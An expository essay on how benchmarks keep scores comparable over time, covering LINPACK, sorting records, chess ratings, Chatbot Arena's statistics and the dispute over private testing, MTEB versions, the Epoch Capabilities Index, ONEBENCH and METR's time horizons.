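Students' average test scores change by a few points a decade, whereas computers have become millions of times faster. AI evaluators face a problem closer to that of measuring computer speed.

In 1979 the computer scientist Jack Dongarra published the times that various machines took to solve 100 linear equations with LINPACK, a library of mathematical programs. Solving n equations by ordinary elimination takes about 2n³/3 + 2n² arithmetic operations, or 687,000 for n = 100. The Cray-1 supercomputer took a twentieth of a second. At the speed the supercomputer Frontier reached in 2022, the same work would take less than a trillionth of a second, but no real machine could finish that fast because its processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

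The TOP500 list, which started in 1993, ranks supercomputers by how many operations per second they perform while solving a set of equations, and each operator chooses the number of equations. The first computer to top the list solved about 52,000 equations at 60 billion operations per second. In 2022 Frontier solved 24 million equations in about two and a half hours, and its score, still in the same unit, was 18 million times higher.

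Sorting benchmarks went through a similar change. A 1985 article in the magazine *Datamation* proposed timing how long a computer takes to sort a million records of 100 bytes each. In the mid-1980s, a good time was about 15 minutes. The program AlphaSort took seven seconds in 1994, and by 2001 the record was under half a second, so short that startup time mattered as much as sorting time. AlphaSort's developers had already proposed MinuteSort, which measures how much data a machine can sort in one minute.

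PennySort fixes the cost instead. It spreads the price of the computer over three years and allows one cent's worth of running time. A $1,000 computer gets 946 seconds and a $2,000 computer gets half that. Unlike a one-minute limit, this limit slowly changes because a cent buys less every year.

| Benchmark | What stays fixed | What the score counts | Early and later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK 100 | 100 equations | time or speed | problem became too small |
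| TOP500 LINPACK | the kind of problem and the accuracy | operations per second | 60 billion (1993), 1.1 quintillion (2022) |
| Datamation sort | one million records | time | 7 seconds (1994), under 0.5 (2001) |
| MinuteSort | one minute | data sorted | 1.1 gigabytes (1994), 55 terabytes (2016) |
| PennySort | one cent of computer time | data sorted | depends on hardware prices |

MinuteSort and PennySort both fix the resource and set no upper limit on the score. This works only if the unit being scored keeps its meaning. SLALOM, an earlier benchmark by John Gustafson and colleagues, gave computers one minute to calculate the lighting of a room and counted how many patches they could divide its surfaces into. Programmers then found faster algorithms, so scores jumped on the same hardware. TOP500 avoids this problem by counting the operations of ordinary elimination and excluding shortcuts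 that need fewer.

Gustafson and Quinn Snell tried to define achievement more carefully in *HINT: A New Way to Measure Computer Performance* (1995). The computer finds upper and lower bounds for the area under the curve (1 − x)/(1 + x) between x = 0 and x = 1. It cuts the area into strips, computes both bounds, and keeps splitting the strip that contributes most to the gap between them. The quality of the answer is 1 divided by this gap. The curve falls from 1 to 0, so with n equal strips the gap is exactly 1/n, and doubling the number of strips doubles the quality. HINT measures how much quality the machine gains per second, without fixing the problem size or the time.

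HINT has a cleaner unit than LINPACK, but LINPACK lasted, probably because it already had years of results. LINPACK has kept its unit for decades, but its task has moved away from what people care about, since few users need to solve a dense system of 24 million equations. HPCG, a companion benchmark whose calculations move more data per operation, ranks machines differently. In November 2022, Frontier was two and a half times as fast as the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku on LINPACK but slightly slower on HPCG.

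The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry group, accepts breaks in the record instead. It times processors on a suite of real programs, divides a reference machine's time on each program by the measured time, and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. SPEC released suites in 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2017, and after each transition it stops accepting results for the old one. It had good reason to drop some programs, such as a matrix program in the 1989 suite that compiler writers had found a way to speed up several times over. That gain had little to do with the processors.

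SPEC offers no formula for converting scores between suites, but manufacturers published results for many processors on both the old and new suites. *CPU DB* (Danowitz et al., 2012) used those processors to link the suites into a single history. SPEC could replace its programs freely because old machines still ran and their owners had a reason to test them on both suites.

AI evaluators can easily hold a resource constant too, for example by counting how many software bugs a system fixes for $100. That score has no maximum, but a system could raise it by fixing easy bugs faster without fixing any hard ones. Sorting is unusual because a bigger job is a harder version of the same task. The zero-error horizon, which measures the largest problem a system solves without mistakes, suits such tasks, but most of what people want from AI has no size that an evaluator can increase.

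### Chess ratings

Chess players set each other's difficulty. The rating method that Arpad Elo developed for American chess around 1960 predicts a player's score, with a draw worth half a point, as

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

This is the logistic curve, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 rating points. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is usually between 10 and 40. With K = 20, a player rated 1600 who beats one rated 1800 gains 15 points, and the loser drops 15.

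Elo ratings have no maximum. A player who scored 76% against opponents rated 2800 would settle at 3000, and no one would have to write harder questions. But ratings measure only differences between players in the pool, so they can shift when nobody's strength has changed. If a junior joins a pool of 100 players at 1200, improves, and retires at 1500, the extra 300 points came from the other players, whose average has fallen by 3 points although they play as well as before. Ratings inflate when players leave with fewer points than they joined with.

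Fast-improving juniors had this effect on the ratings of the international chess federation, FIDE. In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance to 2000. A player at 1000 went to 1400 and one at 1500 went to 1700, so the gap between them shrank from 500 points to 300. The correction may have made the ratings more accurate, but anyone comparing a club player's rating from 2023 with one from 2025 needs to know about it.

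Separate pools cause a different problem. In the 1980s most leading women played mainly against other women, and FIDE concluded that this pool was underrated. In 1987 it added 100 points to the ratings of all active women except Susan Polgar, who had played mostly against men. This moved Polgar out of first place among women, although FIDE had too few games between the pools to estimate the shift well.

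Comparing ratings with an outside standard can reveal drift. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used a strong chess program to judge the moves of players who had the same rating in different decades. The quality of play at a given rating had hardly changed since the 1970s, so ratings had inflated little or not at all. This check was possible because the records of old games include every move. The same kind of check would work for old AI systems if someone had kept their answers.

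Computer chess also shows how a rating pool can stop separating the strongest players. The best programs play so well that nearly all games from the normal starting position end in draws, so two programs of different strength look almost equal. Organisers now have to make the test harder by starting many of their matches from lopsided positions, and they let each program play both sides.

### How Chatbot Arena rates AI systems

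Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, brought this approach to AI in 2023. A visitor types a question, two anonymous systems answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes. Visitors supply new questions every day, so the test is open-ended.

Arena first used Elo's updates, then switched in December 2023 to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve but fits all votes at once. Elo's updates give recent games more weight, which suits people whose strength changes. A fixed version of an AI system should have a fixed rating, and *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that the batch fit converges to such a rating if one exists, while the running updates do not. The University of Michigan (2025) reported a comparison in which Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only if all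 systems had about the same number of votes, while Glicko, a method from e-sports, handled uneven vote counts better.

The curve also shows how precise a score can be. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its standard error is about 11 points, so the 95% range extends roughly 22 points either way. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a listing, though most systems collect more.

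### What happens when systems enter

The main criticism of Arena came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer whose systems Arena ranks. They found that large developers could test many private variants of a system and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores gives an inflated result. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation, but they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The gain depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, which would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first figure and about 27 for the second. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators called the assumed spread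 arbitrary and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The operators' figure is about what pure luck would produce. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is 6 points, and the best of 50 identical systems would score 14 points too high on average. With ten variants and 1,000 votes each, the excess would be 17 points, and 2,000 more votes would reduce it to 6. Singh and colleagues also submitted the same system twice and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other systems in between. As LMArena replied, a gap of this size is ordinary noise, but a developer with many attempts can exploit it.

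When the variants really differ, the gain doesn't fade. Two versions of another Cohere system scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is hard to explain by chance alone. LMArena sees no harm in this, because the developer has found the version people prefer. But voters' preferences in short anonymous chats are not the same as general ability. The Llama 4 version that did well on Arena was one Meta had customised for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

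Singh and colleagues also tested how much developers could gain by training on Arena's data. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a small system's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, instead of live votes. That makes the size of the gain less certain, but it does little to reduce the concern that training on Arena data helps, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

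### What happens when systems leave

Retiring systems matters more for a long record than testing them privately. Of the 243 public systems that Singh and colleagues tracked, 205 had almost stopped receiving votes, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired system keeps its old results, and newer systems are compared with it through opponents that both have faced.

This works if the questions stay similar, but the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. A retired system that was good at Russian would not gain rating points from this change. Singh and colleagues simulated four systems whose strengths depended on the type of question, then changed the mix of questions halfway through. Retiring one system at that point changed the final ranking of all four. In a second simulation, they limited which pairs were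 compared among seven systems of known strength, and the resulting ranking put four of them in the wrong positions.

The two simulations show that the damage can happen but do not measure how much has occurred in Arena. Singh and colleagues warn that retirements could split the real network of comparisons, but they do not show that it has split.

Arena has fixed part of this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has given less weight to frequent pairings since July 2025, and it still counts votes involving systems no longer on the leaderboard. It now publishes a list of retired systems. Since September 2025, it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several private variants and withdraw them, which Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to prohibit. Arena says its weighting keeps scores unbiased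 however often it samples each system. Weighting can correct for uneven numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired system would have answered questions that people began asking later.

### Arena in 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena now also has leaderboards for images, video, web programming and AI agents.

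Arena keeps changing how it measures systems. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats contain longer and harder requests, and the votes showed two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and systems from the developer whose system had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model and warned that older scores might shift slightly. In September and October it redefined two of the measures on its agent leaderboard because the old versions gave systems no credit for avoiding mistakes in the first place, and many systems moved on the leaderboard.

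Each of these changes was probably an improvement, and Arena documented them and promised to recalculate older agent scores. NAEP would still have run the old and new versions side by side for a while. On Arena's main leaderboard, a 100-point lead over a system from 2024 means that voters would prefer the higher-rated system about 64% of the time, provided that the 2024 system would do as well on today's questions as it did on those from 2024.

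Arena also has to look for harder questions. Its supply of questions is unlimited, but few are hard enough to help rank the best systems. If visitors ask easy questions, the best systems all answer well and the votes reflect style or chance. In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total and distinguish the systems more clearly.

### A battery in numbered versions

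The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) has grown without any attempt to put its scores on a single scale. It tests embedding systems, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. MTEB appeared in 2022 with 58 datasets, and later extensions cover more than 250 languages.

MTEB's maintainers hold constant everything that could affect a score. Each result records which version of the code, the dataset and the system produced it, according to *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025). If someone finds mislabelled examples, the corrected dataset gets a new version. The main English battery has a second version with its own name, and the original remains available as a "legacy" benchmark. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, but additions elsewhere do not change a published score on either.

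The scheme depends on discipline. Chung and colleagues admit that while they were rebuilding MTEB for more languages, minor software updates sometimes broke compatibility with older versions, which annoyed frequent users. They also had trouble reproducing some of the developers' self-reported results when replacing them with verified ones, because systems needed particular prefixes or settings that the standard code did not supply.

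Versions also don't stop developers from training for the test. MTEB therefore reports a "zero-shot score", the percentage of its datasets that a system did not train on. On the legacy English benchmark, the highest-ranked systems had trained on some of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers at first hid every system whose developers disclosed such training. Users pointed out that this penalized developers for being honest, so the maintainers now show the zero-shot score next to the benchmark score.

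Old systems are easier to retest on MTEB than on Arena. Many embedding systems are small and free to download, so anyone can run a 2022 system on a 2025 battery and create the link that the numbered versions do not provide. Nobody can retest a commercial chatbot once its developer has switched it off.

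## Statistical fits that join existing AI benchmarks

Numbered versions keep every published score valid, but they don't show how scores on one version relate to scores on the next. The Epoch Capabilities Index relates scores across dozens of benchmarks, using only results that developers and evaluators have already published. The method works if enough systems have been tested on more than one benchmark.

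### How the index works

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would hold 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They left out systems with fewer than four scores, because those do little to connect the benchmarks. A logistic curve predicts each score from the system's ability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predictions come as close as possible to the real scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the quantity that the program minimised in this version of the index, for M systems and B benchmarks:

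sum of (predicted score − actual score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all squared abilities, difficulties and slopes)

The second part is a penalty on large values, a technique called regularisation. Its weight is only about 0.0004 with 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, but it prevents perfect scores from producing an infinite ability estimate.

WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, sets the zero and the unit of the ability scale. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the curve predicts that they will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The public index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the index.

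### What the fit found

The best systems gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit uses no release dates, so this steady rise was not built into it. The ten best systems were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at that rate.

As an outside check, the researchers compared the abilities with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete about half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the systems and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Any two measures of AI progress will agree to some extent over a period in which everything improved, so it is more informative to compare this result with those for single benchmarks. R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97,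 but with only about ten systems.

The fitted line is horizon = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58). A gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.) Nobody can repeat this check on the current index, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists the time horizon among the inputs.

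A single number per system predicts some benchmark scores poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, the fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two numbers per system explained most of the variation. The first was general ability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

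### Has progress accelerated?

In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below their threshold of a doubling. Their method detected a simulated doubling within months, but it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

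Later estimates also found an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated it at 90%. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, had gained 14 points a year, while the best non-reasoning systems had gained 6. The ratio of 2.3 depends partly on where the slower trend begins. Epoch AI started it with GPT-4, which was a large jump and was not overtaken for almost a year. This makes the trend flatter than it would be if it included earlier systems.

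Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared the index with other measures, including the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The mathematics score uses benchmarks that also feed into the index, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

### What happens to old scores after a refit

The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 systems. One addition is EBR-bench, a complex board game that tests whether AI systems learn from experience, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July. Each refit can move even a system that nobody has retested, though Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight. Two of its published tables let us check this, one whose newest system dates from December 2025 and one from 1 September 2026:

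| System | Earlier table | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
| Dolly 2.0 | 81.9 | 88.8 | +6.9 |

Well-tested systems in the middle of the scale hardly moved. At the bottom, the distance between LLaMA-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank by 12%, so a point there no longer means exactly what it did before. At the top, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro swapped places. All these changes are within the published error ranges. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding benchmarks, because some systems probably received new scores, and the September fit left out pre-2023 systems that the earlier fit included.

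Fixing the scores of two systems also affects the scores of all the others. Suppose new results reduce the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%. Epoch AI would stretch the scale to keep them 20 points apart, which would also stretch all other distances. A system at 162 would rise to 162.6, and one at 89 would fall to 86.8.

Evaluators could avoid such shifts by freezing the difficulties and slopes of the old benchmarks. Each system's estimated ability would then depend only on its own scores, so an old system without new results would keep its value. Epoch AI freezes difficulties and slopes for its separate mathematics and software engineering indices, but not for its general index. But freezing would make a benchmark's first estimated difficulty permanent, and first estimates are often poor.

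The index also changes if a benchmark is split into two similar halves because, as Ho and colleagues point out, this doubles the benchmark's weight. As a rough illustration, if a system's estimated ability is 2 on three benchmarks and 3 on a fourth, the average is 2.25. Splitting the fourth in two raises the average to 2.4. This matters in practice because the current list includes two versions each of ARC-AGI and OSWorld and four entries for FrontierMath.

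Adding benchmarks helps only if enough systems connect them. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the institute, Anthropic's private version of the index covers about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The private version's scores can't be compared directly with the public index because too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

### Benchmarks that are too new

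A new benchmark usually starts with scores close to zero, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think that their fit therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Two systems are enough to see how this could happen. Suppose o3, with an ability of 2.51, scores 3% on a new benchmark, and GPT-5, with 2.65, scores 5%. The only curve through both points has a difficulty of 3.4. If o3's score changes by one percentage point, the answer changes a great deal:

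| o3's score | GPT-5's score | Slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| 3% | 5% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 4% | 5% | 1.7 | 4.4 |

An error in one direction lowers the estimated difficulty by 0.3 units, while the same error in the other direction raises it by 1.0, which is equivalent to almost two years of progress. Random errors therefore push the estimate up on average. More systems would reduce the problem, but the estimate becomes reliable only when some of them score well above zero.

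Faulty items also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath. A system that solved every valid problem and got no credit for the rest would have scored 57%, and the curve would have rated its ability barely above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI now divides such scores by the highest attainable score, so a raw score of 50% counts as 88%, but this corrects only for errors that have been found.

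### Benchmarks that are too old

The index has no maximum, but it still needs benchmarks on which the best systems fail some items. Suppose a system gets perfect scores on four benchmarks as easy as WinoGrande and has no other results. If we hold the benchmarks' difficulties fixed, the original formula with its penalty gives the system an ability of 3.9, far above GPT-5, while a penalty one-tenth as strong gives 4.95. That difference, equal to about two years of progress, would come only from the researchers' choice of penalty.

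Epoch AI changed the method in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the new version, which is Bayesian and calculates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. It drops the penalty on abilities and difficulties, and no longer uses WinoGrande to set the scale during the fit. A system now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after corrections for guessing and known errors. This rule would sensibly exclude the system with four perfect scores, but a new system could also be too good to receive a value.

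Even below 100%, a high score measures ability less precisely than a middling one. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would locate a system's ability to within about 0.75 index points, whereas 95% would locate it only to within about 4. This simplified calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy across the scale. Epoch AI's new version assumes that the noise shrinks towards the ends, so the uncertainty at 95% is only 2.3 times what it is at 50%, instead of more than five times. Which assumption is better depends on the source of the noise, because luck affects scores less near 100% but undetected errors in the answer key affect them just as much.

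The September table, which Epoch AI calculated with the old method, shows wide ranges for the highest-scoring models. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress. The central values for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all fall inside that range. The range for GPT-5.1 is about a third as wide, partly because GPT-5.1 is close to GPT-5, which has no uncertainty by definition.

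A high index value does not show that a system can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026. Epoch AI tried both on real tasks from its own work, and neither met the standard it sets for employees.

### Fitting more than one ability

The separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show which systems are specialists. A system that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics benchmarks than its overall score would suggest. But these indices cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because the method scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index.

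*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each system instead of one. The Lab had tried to place people on the same scale as AI and found that a single number was not enough, because most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. The new version weights the four abilities separately for each benchmark and lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. The abilities that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and old question-answering tests.

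This version predicted left-out scores far better than a single number did. But the comparison included the human results, so it does not show how much using four numbers would improve predictions for AI systems alone.

The data were also too sparse to determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the same program produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new release tends to improve on its predecessor. The second assumption is awkward in a measure of progress because it presupposes some of that progress. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs disagreed with the other six about the human groups and 18 older or smaller systems, and this disagreement moved some forecasts by months or years.

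The old question-answering tests no longer link earlier AI systems to current ones. On the eight benchmarks that best define question-answering ability, the newest systems with results date from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of them scored around 90%. No leading system has been tested on these benchmarks since, so the fit can only estimate how today's systems would score. Running them again would be cheap and would restore the link, although near-perfect scores would add little precision.

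### A growing pool of single items

The index uses only each benchmark's overall score, so it doesn't account for which questions a system got right. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, instead split benchmarks into individual items and pool them. Their method has operations for adding an item, adding a system, and recording how the systems that attempted an item rank on it. Users can search for a topic such as immunology and get a ranking based only on the matching items.

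Turning every result into a ranking lets the pool combine right-or-wrong answers, graded scores and human votes. To join the rankings, the researchers use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each system a positive strength. First place goes to a system with a probability equal to its share of the total strength, second place goes to one of the remaining systems in the same way, and so on. For three systems,

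chance of the order A, B, C = A/(A + B + C) × B/(B + C)

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the order from strongest to weakest has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The program searches for the strengths that make the recorded rankings most probable.

If the model is correct and enough comparisons connect all the systems, the estimates approach the true strengths as data accumulate. Not every system has to attempt every item. When each item ranks k of M systems chosen at random, the number of items needed grows roughly as (M log M)/k.

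The researchers tested the rankings against four existing leaderboards, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

| Leaderboard | Elo | Bradley–Terry | Borda count | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VHELM | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

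Plackett–Luce came closest each time. A τ of 0.64 still means that 18% of pairs, or about 16 of the 91 pairs among 14 systems, are in the opposite order. The leaderboards' rankings came from average scores, the method Ghosh and colleagues want to replace, so a disagreement does not prove that their ranking is wrong.

The rankings remained stable when the researchers randomly deleted up to 95% of the data, either by removing whole items or by removing individual systems' results. Random deletion leaves some old systems with results on new items and some new systems with results on old ones. In a long record, however, old systems typically have no results on the newest items. The experiment therefore shows that evaluators can skip up to 95% of the measurements in a test, but not that rankings stay stable over years of growth.

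The guarantees have similar limits. In the Plackett–Luce model, the odds that A finishes above B do not depend on which other systems are present. This does not guarantee stability under new systems, because it applies to the model's probabilities, and the order of the estimated strengths can still change. In the earlier example with nine tests, suppose we split every ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model, which is Plackett–Luce for two systems. When every system has taken every test, this fit ranks systems by their number of wins. Systems 1 and 2 would tie until system 4 was added, and then system 2 would lead, as it does under win rates. The method can also violate agreement under pooling, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, although they saw no serious problem in their data.

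### What a ranking leaves out

The method keeps only the order of the systems on each item and discards the size of each lead. On a graded item, winning by one point counts as much as winning by fifty. Less information is lost with right-or-wrong items of equal slope, because the items that only one of two systems solves are enough to estimate the distance between them. The rankings don't show whether the items are easy or hard, and an item that every system solves contributes nothing. A pool that keeps growing can therefore stop separating the best systems if the new items are no harder than the old ones.

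Ghosh and colleagues also measured how well a ranking survives a change of items. They compared the ranking from the whole pool with rankings from random samples and from items on particular topics:

| Number of items | τ for random items | τ for items on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A thousand random items nearly reproduce the full ranking, but a thousand items on one topic reverse the order of about 8% of pairs. The gap narrows at 10,000 items, perhaps because a search that returns that many includes some that are barely related to the topic. All of these items come from the pool that produced the full ranking, so new material from outside it could change the order more.

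### Choosing items for each system

Evaluators can shorten a test more by choosing items to suit each system than by removing items at random. In adaptive testing, a program starts with a rough estimate of a system's ability, picks the most informative item for that level, and revises the estimate after each answer. If an item has a slope of 1, its information is p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 units takes about 45 items if their difficulty matches the system's ability, but about 250 if they are 3 units too easy and 630 if they are 4 units too easy. Two systems can take entirely different items and still get comparable results if the difficulty estimates are accurate.

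*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive testing to language models. On MMLU, it gave less noisy results with a fiftieth of the items, and the results agreed better with other tests of the same skill. *metabench* (Kipnis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a fixed selection of less than 3% of the items from six benchmarks, and reconstructs the original scores with an average error of 1.24 percentage points. That error is very small in the middle of the scale, but for a system scoring 98% it is equivalent to a whole unit of ability.

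Both methods rely on item difficulties that researchers estimated from the results of systems that had already taken the items. If no system has solved an item, its difficulty has no finite estimate, so an adaptive program has no sound basis for deciding when to use it. Adaptive testing makes better use of existing items but cannot supply harder ones.

When evaluators write harder items, they can keep some old ones as anchors to link the two versions of the test. They can check the anchors by estimating each one's difficulty twice, once from the old systems' results and once from the new systems' results. If one anchor has become much easier relative to the others, its answer may have leaked, and they can stop using it to link the versions. This check would miss a leak that affects all the anchors equally, because it would look the same as a gain in ability.

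The two versions of FrontierMath offer a similar opportunity, since some systems have been tested on both. For those systems, however, Epoch AI uses only the score on the second version. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice, but how much harder one version is than the other must then be estimated in the fit from results on other benchmarks.

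## A measure extended in use: METR's time horizon

METR puts old and new tasks on one scale by timing how long people take to complete them. A task that takes a skilled programmer two hours has a difficulty of two hours, so comparing an old test with a new one doesn't require AI systems that have taken both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a metric based on this scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a system has a given chance of success, usually 50%.

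METR's chart of time horizons has been unusually influential for a benchmark. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, reports that the AI 2027 forecasting team called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR has extended the set of tasks used for the chart twice, in January and November 2026.

### How the horizon works

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if nobody has completed it. Each system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the logistic curve to the results. The system's ability is the natural logarithm of its 50% horizon, and the task's difficulty is the natural logarithm of its length. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon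 multiplied by (1/4)^(1/slope).

Suppose a system solves 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. The tasks become 16 times longer and the odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4 to 1/4, so the slope is 1. The curve crosses 50% at one hour, the geometric mean of the two lengths. The system therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

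A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The 50% chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so a system may reliably solve some one-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

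Hours look like an ideal unit for a growing test because a task can take a person anywhere from a second to several years. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that one graph could include both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. METR also fits each system separately, so adding a new system never changes the horizons of the others. Near-copies of a task still have some effect, because each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n. Four similar tasks therefore count as much as two unrelated ones.

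A task's length can indicate its difficulty only if the task is more than a collection of short ones. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up and finish in an hour. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex program, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

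Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI, however, so human time does not give a growing record of AI results a common unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating human time to AI difficulty, using the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

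### From 170 tasks to 228

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1. It kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, though it revised 53 of them, and added 73 new ones. Tasks of eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, because some were no longer available, some needed different software, and others had never been near the frontier. It published these before-and-after figures for seven of them:

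| System | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
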